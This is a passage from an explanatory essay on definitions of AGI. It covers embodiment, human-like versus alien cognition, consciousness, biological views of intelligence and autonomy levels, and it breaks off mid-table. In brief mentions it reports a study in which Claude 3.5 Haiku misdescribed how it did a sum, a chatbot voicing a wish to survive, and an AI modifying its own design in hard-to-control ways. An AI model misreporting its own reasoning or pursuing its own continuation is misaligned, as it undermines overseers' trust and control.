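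In his 2022 open letter *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus extended the idea from making coffee to working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. He offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not manage three of five tasks in 2029, including this one. The other four involve films, novels, computer code and mathematical proofs, so Musk could win the bet with a system that has no body. A version of the list in Fortune (2022) also requires only "some" of the five. Marcus's later list of ten tasks, written with Brundage, contains no physical task. He seems to treat cooking as good evidence of generality rather than a condition of it.

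Tan and Jaiswal defend a stricter view. To the objection that AGI is about learning, planning and reasoning, while steering around obstacles and controlling an arm are just robotics, they reply that one could remove vision and language from AGI in the same way, until only abstract reasoning remained. This shows that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary, but not that physical tasks must fall inside it. Whether to include them depends on what one wants to predict, since they matter for when machines will replace plumbers but not for when machines will prove new theorems.

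### The choice to leave physical tasks out

Morris and colleagues, who define levels of AGI by comparing systems with skilled adults, require AGI to have cognitive abilities but not physical ones. They note that most definitions do the same and that machines' physical abilities seem to lag behind their other ones.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say this exclusion of physical tasks is unexplained. They find it especially puzzling because physical tasks seem no harder to test than mental ones. They also object that it ranks the mental above the physical, which is a value judgement and may influence which systems people build.

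Morris and colleagues give only a thin explanation for leaving physical ability out of their definition of AGI. They point out that robots lag behind, but that is a reason to expect physical competence later, not a reason to exclude it from the definition. They have a better reply to the charge that they rank mental ability above physical ability, which is that physical ability adds to a system's generality without being required for AGI. This fits ordinary judgments of intelligence, since people don't think a woman who loses the use of her arms and legs has become less intelligent. But their matrix can't record the added generality, because its "general" column covers only non-physical tasks. A robot that reasoned as well as a chatbot and could also nurse a patient would be in the same cell as the chatbot.

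*A Definition of AGI* also leaves out motor skills and touch, and it gives a clearer reason. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". An actuator is a part that produces movement, such as a motor.

This is not a good reason, because much of physical skill depends on the brain rather than on such parts. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, contains about four-fifths of the neurons in the human brain. A person who controls a robot arm remotely can often do chores with it that the robot's own software cannot. The arm is the same, so the difference must come from how it is controlled. By leaving out motor skills, Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore leave out part of what minds do.

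### Intelligence from the ground up

In the late 1980s, Rodney Brooks of MIT proposed a way of building robots that gave the body a much larger role. Most earlier robots used their sensors to build an internal model of a room, used the model to make a plan, and then carried it out. If somebody moved a chair in the meantime, the plan could fail. Brooks connected sensing to action more directly, through layers of simple behaviour that all ran at once. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards places worth exploring. A higher layer could override a lower one. No layer needed a complete map, because the robot could look again. People call this approach situated robotics because the robot's behaviour depends on its surroundings.

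Brooks aimed to reproduce the abilities of insects before those of people. He defended this order by pointing out that evolution took far longer to produce animals that could perceive and move around than to get from them to human language and reasoning. He inferred that perception and movement are the hard part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place.

LLMs became good at language and expert knowledge without first learning to walk, which is evidence that physical skills do not have to come first. But the slower progress of robots suggests that Brooks was right about physical skills being harder.

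*Embodied Intelligence* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces how others developed such ideas. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier argued in 1999 that an agent's shape, weight and friction do some of the work that people usually credit to its brain. For example, engineers have built pairs of legs that walk down a gentle slope with no motor or computer. In 2005 the psychologist Linda Smith proposed the "embodiment hypothesis", that human thinking develops from physical interaction with the world, as when infants learn how objects behave by handling them.

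Jiang and colleagues conclude that embodied intelligence is a foundation for AGI and one of the most viable ways to reach it. The evidence from infants does not support a stronger claim, because it concerns how humans acquire intelligence, and a machine might acquire it differently. Infants also have to learn through their bodies because they cannot yet learn by reading.

### How words get their meaning

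Another argument for a body starts from language. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols can mean anything to a system that only connects them with other symbols. He compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead only to more characters, so the learner would never find out what any of them referred to.

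Goertzel uses the word "apple" as an example. A system without senses knows apples only through related words and database entries, while one that can see, taste and throw them also knows roughly how long their stems are and how the bitterness of an unripe apple differs from that of other fruits. People could in principle write all this down, but they rarely do, and they are hardly aware of knowing much of it. Prepositions are even harder to spell out. Cyc, Lenat's hand-written store of common sense, distinguished 14 meanings of "in", but Goertzel thought that none of them quite captured what people understand by the word.

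The problem is real, but solving it doesn't clearly require a body. A system with a camera could connect the word "apple" with how apples look, and developers now train many models on images as well as text. Goertzel himself says that to show it has grounded the word, a system must do more than tell apples from other things. It should also draw useful conclusions about apples, and use them as metaphors, about as fluently as a person. A model that had never touched an apple might pass this test. Someone who still denied that it understood the word would have to propose a different test or claim that understanding requires something no test of behaviour can detect.

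Tan and Jaiswal accept that systems can have many separate intellectual abilities without a body, but argue that AGI "cannot emerge" without one. They give two main reasons.

One argument that AGI needs a body is that planning depends on physical facts. To tell which routes through a building are feasible, for example, a system must know how high the ceilings are and how much weight the floors can bear. But a removal firm's planner can get these facts from a drawing without visiting the building, so the example shows only that a planner needs information about bodies, and doesn't show that it needs a body of its own.

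The other reason is that language describes reality incompletely. "Pork belly can be eaten" leaves out that people should cook it first and that some religions forbid it. An explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat eventually depends on other people having eaten bananas of a similar shade. This is a good point about where knowledge comes from, but someone can answer the question without having eaten the bananas, just as most people know that death cap mushrooms are poisonous without having tried one.

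Tan and Jaiswal also predicted that most discerning AI researchers would not be fully convinced by a claim to AGI until a robot had worked for a long time in the real, uncontrolled world. Brockman and Huang did not wait for such a robot before declaring in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but they are two executives, and the prediction was about most researchers.

### A body and a library

Goertzel thinks that a body is unnecessary in theory, but that trying to create AGI entirely without one would be foolish. His main reason is that a system learns many things at once by controlling a body. It has to pursue some goals over seconds and others over hours, which is practice for planning. It also has to keep track of its own position and abilities, which is practice for thinking about its own mind. A system could learn each of these skills in other ways, but they would be less closely connected.

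He nevertheless rejects the view that a system should learn everything through its body. He calls his alternative a "post-embodied" mind, which has one or more bodies but also has knowledge it did not gain through any of them.

Goertzel's example is the rule that if X gives Y to Z, then Z has Y. Someone can tell the system this rule, but the system also has to work out whether X still has Y. If Ben gives Izabela a ball, he no longer has it, but if he gives her a cold, he may well still have it. There are too many such cases for anyone to list, so the system starts from the rule it was told and learns them by watching what happens. He admits that this works only if what the system perceives matches what it reads, which designers would have to arrange.

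Goertzel also considered whether a system could get its common sense from text on the Internet. He thought this was circular, because understanding the text would require common sense. This was a reasonable worry in 2004, but LLMs have largely overcome it by learning language and a good deal of common sense together. So he probably underestimated how far a system could get without a body, although this does not refute his claim that a body would help.

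Many recent robots resemble his post-embodied mind in that they have learned far more about places such as kitchens from text than from sight. *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) describes a common design in which a language model interprets an instruction and breaks it into steps, which the robot then carries out.

### The case from text alone

According to Morris and colleagues, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that LLMs can discuss a wide range of topics, perform many kinds of task, work in several languages and learn from a few examples. None of these abilities requires a body, so if they are enough for generality, a body is irrelevant to whether a system is AGI.

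The success of these models also weakens the claim that a system must have a body to learn about the physical world. People have written a lot about what happens when things fall, melt or catch fire, and LLMs can learn some of this from text. Similarly, people who have been blind from birth can learn from conversation that orange is more similar to red than to blue.

A defender of embodiment can reply that LLMs depend on bodies indirectly, since people with eyes and hands wrote their training text. This is true, but a defender who says so concedes that the learner itself does not need a body. The case for embodiment would be stronger if text left out something that general intelligence requires. Text surely leaves out a lot of physical skill, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. The success of LLMs is therefore good evidence that a system can learn to do much mental work without a body,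 but it is hardly evidence about physical tasks such as cooking.

### What counts as a body

Tan and Jaiswal's definition of embodiment includes virtual environments as well as physical ones. Goertzel recommends simulated bodies, partly because robotics projects tend to get stuck on engineering problems and never reach the interesting questions about thinking. In 2004 he thought simulated worlds were still much poorer than the real one.

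A software agent is a harder case because it may read a screen, click a button and see what changes, which gives it something like senses and actions. Burnell and colleagues list controlling a body or robot and controlling a computer, through key presses and mouse movements, as two ways of generating actions. They also say a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, although each additional one probably helps.

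Whether a software agent's access to a computer is enough depends on why someone thinks AGI needs a body.

| Reason for wanting a body | Robot | Simulated body | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do physical work | Yes | No | No |
| To connect words with things | Yes | Partly | Partly, if it can process images |
| To practise pursuing goals over time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To cope with a world that does not wait | Yes | Only if the simulation keeps running | Sometimes |

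A web page usually stays the same until a software agent acts on it, but a robot's surroundings can change while it is still deciding what to do, as when a pan of milk boils over. The claim that AGI needs a body excludes nearly all the systems companies are now building if only robots count as embodied, but very few if software agents also count.

Even a physical body need not resemble a human one. Goertzel points out that Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, became highly articulate and understood the world mainly through touch. He would rather give an AI sensitive skin than a camera and a few bump sensors.

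### Levels of embodied AGI

Wang and Sun define embodied AGI as the overlap between AGI and embodied AI. Their definition leaves open whether AGI could exist without a body. They propose five levels of embodied AGI, modelled on those for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the robot can do | Comparable driving ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One task, such as grasping objects, even in unfamiliar surroundings | Controlling speed |
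| 2 | Instructions with several steps, using a fixed set of skills | Parking |
| 3 | Many kinds of task, adjusting as things change, but unreliably when a task is new | Complex driving with a human monitoring |
| 4 | A broad range of tasks it has never seen | Most driving, with little human help |
| 5 | Nearly everything people need from day to day, with human-like social understanding | All driving, with no human help |

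A May 2025 paper placed existing systems between levels 1 and 2. GraspVLA could grasp objects under different lighting and against different backgrounds, but it could do nothing else. Helix came close to level 2 because it could break a complex instruction into steps and divide the work between two robots. π0.5 had trained on more varied tasks, but it was mainly better at coping with new places, not new kinds of work.

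The levels combine requirements that need not go together. From level 3 up, a robot must have a full range of senses, including hearing but not necessarily touch, a requirement that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, would not have met. Level 5, the highest, also requires self-awareness, so a robot that did every household chore perfectly but had no sense of itself would not reach it.

### Robots in 2026

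In April 2026, Robert Platt, a roboticist at Northeastern University, told Michigan Public (2026) that his field was changing very fast but had not agreed on how to use machine learning to build effective robots. He was reluctant to predict when household robots would become widespread, pointing out that language models had seemed a long way off until they suddenly arrived.

A contest at the end of 2025 gives some idea of how far AI still is from handling physical work. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, organised by researchers at Stanford, programs controlled a simulated two-armed robot that had to do 50 household jobs, such as picking up rubbish and putting away Halloween decorations. The best entry scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished jobs. The organisers had provided 10,000 recordings of people steering the same robot through the same jobs, so its simulated body was good enough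 for the work, but the programs couldn't control it well enough.

This result is ten months old and comes from a simulation, so the best robots of October 2026 may well do better. But making coffee in one place is still much easier than passing Wozniak's test. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes a robot that can prepare coffee in a busy kitchen, but also reports that robots struggle in unpredictable places. A stranger's home is unpredictable, and the robot would also have to find the kitchen.

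### What evidence could refute

No experiment could show that "general" must include physical work such as cooking, but evidence can show what a definition would miss by leaving such work out. People may have good reasons to include it, and some forecasting questions about AGI do.

A single system that had never had a body but could do the full range of cognitive tasks would refute the claim that a system needs a body to acquire general intelligence. Agüera y Arcas thinks that such systems already exist. Someone who demands the versatility of a well-educated adult can reply that they do not. Before evidence can settle the matter, both sides would have to agree on a standard for general intelligence and agree that a screen and a mouse are not a body.

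Researchers could test whether a body helps by training two copies of a system with the same amount of computation. One copy would spend part of its training controlling a simulated body in a house, while the other would train on more text instead. If the first copy did better at purely mental tasks, such as planning or following a story about people in different rooms, Goertzel would be right, at least for systems of that kind. If it did no better in many such experiments, his claim would look doubtful.

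The same experiment would test the claim that a body is irrelevant to learning, but not the claim that a body is irrelevant to whether a system counts as AGI, because that is again a choice about what the term means.

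## Human-like and alien forms of cognition

Whether AGI has to think like a person is a separate issue from whether it needs a body. A system might think much as people do without having a body, or it might have hands and legs but think in a way that no human would recognise.

Wang argues that every working definition of AI requires a machine to resemble a human mind in some respect. He describes both people and machines by their sequences of perceptions, internal states, and actions. Definitions differ in which of these sequences must match, and he sorts the definitions into five types.

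| Type | What must resemble a person | Example | Research it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Perceptions, internal states and actions | A detailed simulation of a brain | Brain modelling |
| Behaviour | Perceptions and actions | A machine that passes for human in conversation | Chatbots, and programs that reproduce psychological data |
| Capability | Solutions to certain problems | Deep Blue | Practical applications, usually one at a time |
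| Function | The way an ability such as reasoning turns problems into solutions | Soar, a program that models human problem solving | Separate fields for reasoning, learning, planning and so on |
| Principle | The general rule that leads from a lifetime of experience to actions | Wang's own "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" | Theories of rationality |

Deep Blue and Soar are the examples in *Objective and Strategy*, Wang's course page.

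An imagined exchange in Turing's 1950 paper shows how differently the same answer can be judged under each type. An interrogator asks a hidden machine to add 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds, the machine answers 105,621, which is 100 too low, the error a person would make by forgetting to carry a one. This error counts in the machine's favour on the behaviour view but is a failure on the capability view. On the function view, the test is whether the machine has a method that works for any two numbers, and on the structure view, it is whether something like the activity of a human brain produced the answer. Wang would ask whether taking thirty seconds over the sum made sense, given the machine's experience and its other tasks.

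The strictest requirement is that an AI be structured like the human brain. Wang includes projects that model the brain in detail but excludes artificial neural networks, which borrow only a general idea from it, so an LLM would not qualify however well it performed. He objects that this requirement leaves no difference between intelligence and human intelligence. Flying and flying like a bird are both reasonable engineering goals, but an engineer who treated them as the same goal would have rejected the aeroplane because it does not fly like a bird.

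Defining intelligence by behaviour has a similar fault, because an intelligent alien would probably fail a test of conversing like a human. Defining it by capability avoids this fault but requires deciding which problems need intelligence. A common answer is the problems that only people can solve, but then a problem no longer counts once a machine solves it.

Wang objects that focusing on function breaks the field into pieces that do not fit together. Machine-learning researchers, for example, usually treat learning as one algorithm producing another that solves a particular problem. This definition is exact and useful, but narrower than human learning. Rapaport, in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a reply to Wang, is less worried, because mathematics and physics have made progress despite being fragmented, and separate modules might work together under a central coordinator. Critics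 of the search for principles of intelligence doubt that any exist. They think intelligence is too varied for a neat explanation and dismiss the search as "physics envy".

Wang thinks the five are different goals, whereas many researchers assume they are all ways to reach the same one. He says that even an exact simulation of a brain might not behave like the original, because human behaviour also depends on a body and on experience. This is true of a simulated brain alone, but in principle someone could also simulate the body and supply the memories. Turing's sum is a better argument for Wang's view, because no machine can give both the right answer and the typically human wrong one.

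The choice of type also affects what people expect of superintelligence. Wang argues that if intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines may well overtake people, because the set machines can solve keeps growing while the human set stays roughly the same. If intelligence is a set of principles, a machine that follows them will remain understandable to the people who knew those principles well enough to build it. The second conclusion seems hasty, because programmers understand how a chess engine works, but often nobody can explain why one of its moves is the best.

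### Outcome and process

The outcome view defines AGI only by what a system achieves, while the process view also considers how the system works inside. Definitions based on capability or behaviour concern outcomes, and those based on structure concern process. Definitions based on function or principle fall between the two, because they require more than a few matching answers but not the same machinery.

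Morris and colleagues take the outcome view, saying that a definition should concern "capabilities, not processes". The main reason is practical, since somebody who wants to know whether machines will replace accountants needs to know whether machines can do the accounts. People also judge one another by results, as employers do in job interviews. But an employer already knows that the applicant has a human brain, so a good answer at the interview is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a machine.

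In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument for the process view. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up its next reply. It could pass for a person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking in advance. But nobody could build such a machine. If a short conversation had 50 points at which either side could say any of 100 things, the machine would have to store 100^50, or 10^100, conversations, and there are only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine that passes must therefore work differently. Block's example shows that intelligent behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence, but such behaviour is still good evidence of it.

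Even someone who cares only about outcomes has reason to look inside a system, because its workings help to predict how it will do on tasks that nobody has tried yet. For example, one calculator might store every product of two whole numbers below 1,000, about a million entries, while another uses a procedure for multiplying. Both would give the same answers in a test with numbers below 1,000, but the first would fail on larger numbers such as 1,234.

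Safety is another reason to care about process. The abstract of Shanahan's talk *Minds Like Ours* contrasts two routes to human-level AI. An AI designed from first principles may pursue its goals in ways that are hard to predict and therefore hard to control, especially if it can change its own design. The alternative is to make an AI deliberately human-like, most obviously by basing it on the brain. This argument about which kind of AGI to build assumes that both kinds would count as AGI.

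One objection to including human-like processes in the definition of AGI is that a definition should not settle the empirical question of whether a machine can get human-like results without them. Suppose a neuroscientist defines AGI as a system that works like a brain, and then announces that LLMs will never become AGI. Her statement is true by definition, and would remain true even if an LLM later ran a company and proved new theorems, so we learn nothing from it about what LLMs will be able to do.

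She could answer that she cares about brain-like machines for their own sake, and a definition that reflects this is legitimate. It becomes misleading only when she uses it to predict performance. Wang responds that if imitating the brain were the only way to get intelligence, "artificial intelligence" would be a bad concept and people should talk about brain modelling instead. This seems too pessimistic, because engineers would still have had a use for the word "flight" even if flapping wings had been the only way to fly.

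### The space of possible minds

"The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984), by the computer scientist and philosopher Aaron Sloman, proposed comparing minds of every kind, including those of infants, chimpanzees and machines, by what they can and cannot do. Ball (2022) quotes Sloman's conclusion that the space of possible systems "is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". It has many divisions and extremes, rather than a single line between things with minds and things without them or a smooth scale from a thermostat to a person. Sloman told Ball that his ideas had largely gone unnoticed, but Ball reports that several leading AI researchers say the paper had a catalytic effect.

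Later authors have explored the space of possible minds in different ways. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) equates all minds with software and uses this premise to prove that there are infinitely many of them, so the proof won't convince readers who doubt that a mind is software.

In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan reduces the space to a plot with two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. A brick is in the bottom left corner because it has neither. The bottom right corner, for things that are highly conscious but nothing like humans, is empty, and Shanahan calls it the "void of inscrutability". He imagines an entity whose behaviour is as complex as a whole society's but which nobody can understand. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he argues that such an entity cannot be called conscious, even in some inaccessible way, because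 the word "conscious" gets its meaning from how people apply it to one another in a shared world. On this view, the entity belongs next to the brick, if it belongs on the plot at all.

He calls the plot "obviously philosophically problematic" and says its purpose is rhetorical. It still helps show where people disagree about three kinds of system.

- A whole-brain emulation would be a simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. It would be near the top of the plot, but people disagree about how far to the right. If it had a body and others got to know it, Shanahan's approach would probably place it close to humans. Anyone who thinks that consciousness requires living cells would place it at the top left.
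- An idealised reward maximiser such as AIXI would be near the bottom. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No person thinks like this, and no computer can do the calculation. Its mathematical definition is short and clear, but people might be unable to make sense of what it did, in which case it too would end up beside the brick.
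- An LLM, in Shanahan's view, belongs at the edge of the void. It is very human-like in its command of language, but otherwise more exotic than a bee or an octopus, which have bodies and share an evolutionary history with people.

Shanahan restricts his discussion to chatbots like those of early 2024 and leaves out image input, tools and memory between conversations. Many systems of 2026 have all three and so share a little more of the world with their users. His reasons for placing LLMs so near the void are therefore weaker for these systems.

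LLMs also illustrate a problem with using a single axis for human-likeness. They talk like people but in other ways resemble no known animal, so they have no obvious position on it. Any single position is an average that depends on how much weight someone decides to give language.

### Four ways of being alien

When people call a system alien, they may mean its internal workings, its profile of abilities, its errors or its goals. The table shows how a system can be alien in some of these respects but not in others.

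| System | Internal workings | Profile of abilities | Errors | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation of an ordinary adult | Human-like in organisation | Human-like | Human-like | Human-like |
| The same emulation, running 1,000 times faster | Human-like in organisation | Alien | Human-like | Human-like |
| Idealised reward maximiser | Alien | Alien | Alien | Depend on the reward |
| Turing's adding machine | Unknown | Human-like at sums | Human-like | Unknown |
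| LLM chatbot | Mostly alien | Uneven | Mixed | Disputed |

An emulation that did a year's work in nine hours would have alien capabilities, even though each of its thoughts was an ordinary human thought. Conversely, as Turing's machine illustrates, a simple program could produce human-like errors by occasionally failing to carry a one.

LLMs work differently from brains in ways that a conversation does not reveal. Shanahan points out that an LLM produces its answer one token at a time, and a computer could stop for any length of time between two tokens without changing the answer. A child about to catch a ball cannot pause in this way. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, adds that a user can return to an earlier point in a conversation and let it go differently. Because each continuation is partly random, he thinks an LLM is best described as playing a set of possible characters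 at once, which the conversation gradually narrows. He calls the process that produces this human-like behaviour "radically exotic".

He applies the same idea to goals. If a chatbot says it wants to survive, he regards this as role play, because a simple chatbot has no body or personal history to preserve. But he grants that the distinction matters less once a system can act, since an assistant that plays the part of someone sending an email does send it. Whether goals are part of intelligence is a separate dispute. This comparison requires only that a system can express human-like goals without having them for human-like reasons.

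The kinds of errors a system makes can also vary independently of its abilities. Two students may both score 70% in every subject, while one makes arithmetic slips and the other misreads the questions. An LLM's test scores are therefore weak evidence of whether it fails in the way people do.

### How human-like are language models?

The oldest test of human-likeness is Turing's imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

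In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran the Turing test with students and paid online participants. Each interrogator talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was the human. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who knew Internet slang. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, without the persona, 21% of the time.

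Interrogators were right about GPT-4.5 only 27% of the time when it used a persona, so it easily passed Turing's threshold. Without the persona, it passed for human only 36% of the time, so much of its success came from the persona, which people had written for it. If interrogators could not tell a machine from a person, they would choose each half the time. Since they chose the machine 73% of the time, they evidently noticed some difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

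The result shows that an LLM can imitate human conversation for five minutes, but not that it thinks as people do or could keep up the imitation for a month. Wang also notes that Turing never meant the test as a definition of thinking. Turing treated passing as sufficient but not necessary, because he accepted that a machine might think in a way "very different from what a man does" and fail.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Changde Du, Huiguang He and colleagues studied models' concepts by showing them three objects at a time and asking which was the odd one out. With a dog, a cat and a carrot, most people would choose the carrot. The researchers collected 4.7 million choices from the models about 1,854 objects and used them to work out which features the models relied on. They found 66 dimensions, many easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food,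 and the objects fell into groups much like those that people form.

This is good evidence that the models sort objects in roughly the human way. It is weaker evidence about how they do it, because two systems can agree that the carrot is the odd one out for different reasons. The researchers found that people relied more on how objects look, and the models more on which category objects belong to. The similarity also does not show that a machine would arrive at these concepts by itself, since the models learned from text written by people who already had them.

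A study by Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, comes closer to comparing errors. They trained a version of Llama, which they called Centaur, on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychological experiments, including gambles and memory tasks, in which people often choose badly. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than established psychological models did.

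The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers then tested Centaur's short-term memory and found that it could repeat as many as 256 digits, whereas people can usually repeat about seven. A model can therefore reproduce many human mistakes without the limits that cause them in people. This weakens the claim that Centaur explains human thinking, although its good predictions are still valuable.

Researchers can also look inside a model directly. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the approximate size of the answer while another determined the last digit, 5, and together they produced the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one, as taught in school. This explanation was human-like, but the model's process was neither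 the one it described nor the one most people use. The study traced a small number of examples in one model, so it does not show how LLMs in general do arithmetic.

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee, who studies the internal workings of language models, and his co-authors reported finding structures that resemble a global workspace, a term from the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of consciousness. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) explains that, in this theory, most brain activity is local and unconscious, and something becomes conscious when its influence spreads through the whole brain by a kind of broadcast. Conscious processing is slow and flexible, while unconscious processing is fast but stereotyped.

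The finding counts against the view that LLMs are alien at every level, but how strongly depends on what "resemble" means. In *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*, Shanahan lists three distinctive features of a workspace, which are many processes running in parallel, competition between them, and global broadcast. Every layer of a typical LLM reads from a shared channel and adds to it, so the design already includes some form of broadcast. A resemblance that also included competition for limited space would be stronger evidence against the view.

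Even if an LLM closely resembled the architecture described by global workspace theory, that would not show that it is conscious. The theory is one of several and may be wrong or incomplete. It also draws on a design for expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, in which separate modules wrote their results on a shared "blackboard". Hardly anyone thought those programs were conscious. Brains and LLMs might both have something like a workspace simply because it is a good way to combine many kinds of information when solving a problem.

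### Consciousness as a further question

Searle tried to refute "strong AI", by which he meant a program that literally understands, by imagining himself in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese and receive sensible answers, yet Searle understands none of the Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole room might understand Chinese even though he does not, just as no single neuron understands English. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, so that no part of the system was outside him, and still not understand Chinese.

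Whether or not Searle is right, the Chinese room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. Someone could therefore accept his argument and still expect machines to meet Legg's or OpenAI's definition of AGI within a few years.

This is one reason why most definitions leave consciousness out. Another is that nobody knows how to test for it. Wang argues that a definition of intelligence should separate intelligent systems from others, which it cannot do if it relies on a word as vague as "consciousness". Intelligence and consciousness also seem to be separable. Shanahan doubts that general intelligence requires consciousness, and thinks that aspects of consciousness which occur together in humans could occur separately in a machine. For example, it might be aware of its surroundings but feel no emotion and be unable to suffer.

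Some definitions still include consciousness. Rapaport defines AI as the study of how much of cognition a computer can carry out, and he counts consciousness as part of cognition, along with memory, planning and emotion. He replies to Wang that making these vague terms precise is part of the field's work. That is reasonable for a field of research, which can begin with a rough idea of its subject. It is less satisfactory for deciding whether AGI has arrived, because researchers would first have to agree on what consciousness is.

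There is also a moral reason to include consciousness in a definition of AGI. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan observes that people who see a creature as conscious often also feel they should treat it decently, so those who use "AGI" to mean something like a new kind of person will naturally want consciousness included. But the moral question does not depend on generality. If a machine could suffer as a mouse does, it would matter how people treated it, even if it was no more capable than a mouse.

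Shanahan gives the octopus as an example of how opinion about an unfamiliar mind can change without anyone solving the philosophical problem. A report for the British government set out eight criteria for sentience, the capacity to have feelings, and found with high confidence that octopuses met seven. Divers and philosophers described how octopuses explored and played. In 2022 Parliament passed a law recognising octopuses as sentient. All of this relied on observations of the animals' behaviour and nervous systems. The same approach would be harder to apply to LLMs, because they have learned from many human descriptions of feelings and can produce the expected signs on request.

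### Whether only living things can be intelligent

In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) argues that a reasonable definition of intelligence must be grounded in biology. People formed the concept by comparing themselves with one another, then extended it to animals. Organisms depend on their surroundings to stay alive, so things matter to them, and for them intelligence is the ability to survive. Bruiger thinks a definition that refers to neither humans nor natural selection may have no consistent basis. On this view, a machine that doesn't maintain itself is only a tool, and any intelligence it shows belongs to the people who made it.

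One reply to the comparison between artificial intelligence and flight is that birds and aeroplanes share a purpose as well as aerodynamics. Both exist to get some creature from one place to another, and flying would have no point without creatures that want to go somewhere.

This is true, but it only shows that someone has to want the flight. The passengers want to reach Madrid, and the aeroplane takes them there without being alive. Rapaport's account of computation supports a similar reply about thinking. A program can produce the same outputs as a natural process from the same inputs without working in the same way, so a machine that solves a problem need not solve it the way living things do.

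The origin of a concept doesn't determine what it applies to. People first learned about heat from fire and their own bodies, but they can measure the temperature of a star. Bruiger accepts that all living things are intelligent in his sense, since they have all succeeded in living. That includes bacteria, which have survived for billions of years but can't do long division. Defined as the ability to survive, intelligence is a poor guide to the abilities at issue in debates about AGI.

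Bruiger's claim about tools is also too sweeping. AlphaZero found ways of playing chess that surprised grandmasters and that none of its programmers knew, so its skill does not seem to have been theirs. The programmers did choose the goal of winning, as Bruiger might reply, but choosing a goal is different from being able to achieve it.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence and ties consciousness to being a living organism. His view therefore allows for an AGI that is highly intelligent but feels nothing. Bruiger also accepts that intelligence need not involve felt experience, so his claim that intelligence is biological needs support other than Seth's argument about consciousness.

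*Only what is alive can be conscious*, a comment on Seth's view, contrasts it with an essay in which Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika, both of Google, argue that life is itself computational. If they are right, the line between organisms and computers is less sharp than Seth's position requires, and a suitable program might count as alive. Seth could reply that a simulated storm does not make anyone wet. The two sides would first have to settle whether simulated life is more like the storm or more like a simulated sum, which is as good as a real one.

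## Autonomy, goals, and whether AGI is one system or many

OpenAI has described AGI in at least three ways, which differ on whether an AGI has to act by itself. Its charter requires "highly autonomous systems". Brockman and Sutskever's *The OpenAI Mission* has "automated systems" instead, but otherwise keeps the charter's wording. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and does not mention autonomy. More recently, *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), restated the company's mission without defining AGI.

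The small difference between "autonomous" and "automated" could matter. A dishwasher is automated because it finishes the job without help, but it is hardly autonomous because it never decides what to do. A system that did most paid work on command would satisfy Brockman and Sutskever's wording, but perhaps not the charter's.

Autonomy has two parts, how long a system can work without direction and how far it chooses its own goals. Legg and Hutter's agent has only the first, because it takes every action by itself but its environment determines what earns a reward. Neither part appears in the definitions by Legg, Shanahan, Marcus, Chollet, and Hendrycks and co-authors.

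### Levels of autonomy

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from performance and generality. They describe six ways people and AI can share a task, and estimate how capable a system must be before each is likely to work. Their examples and estimates date from 2023.

| Level | Who does what | Example | Capability that makes it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
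| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and uses AI for routine parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | The person and the AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the work | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
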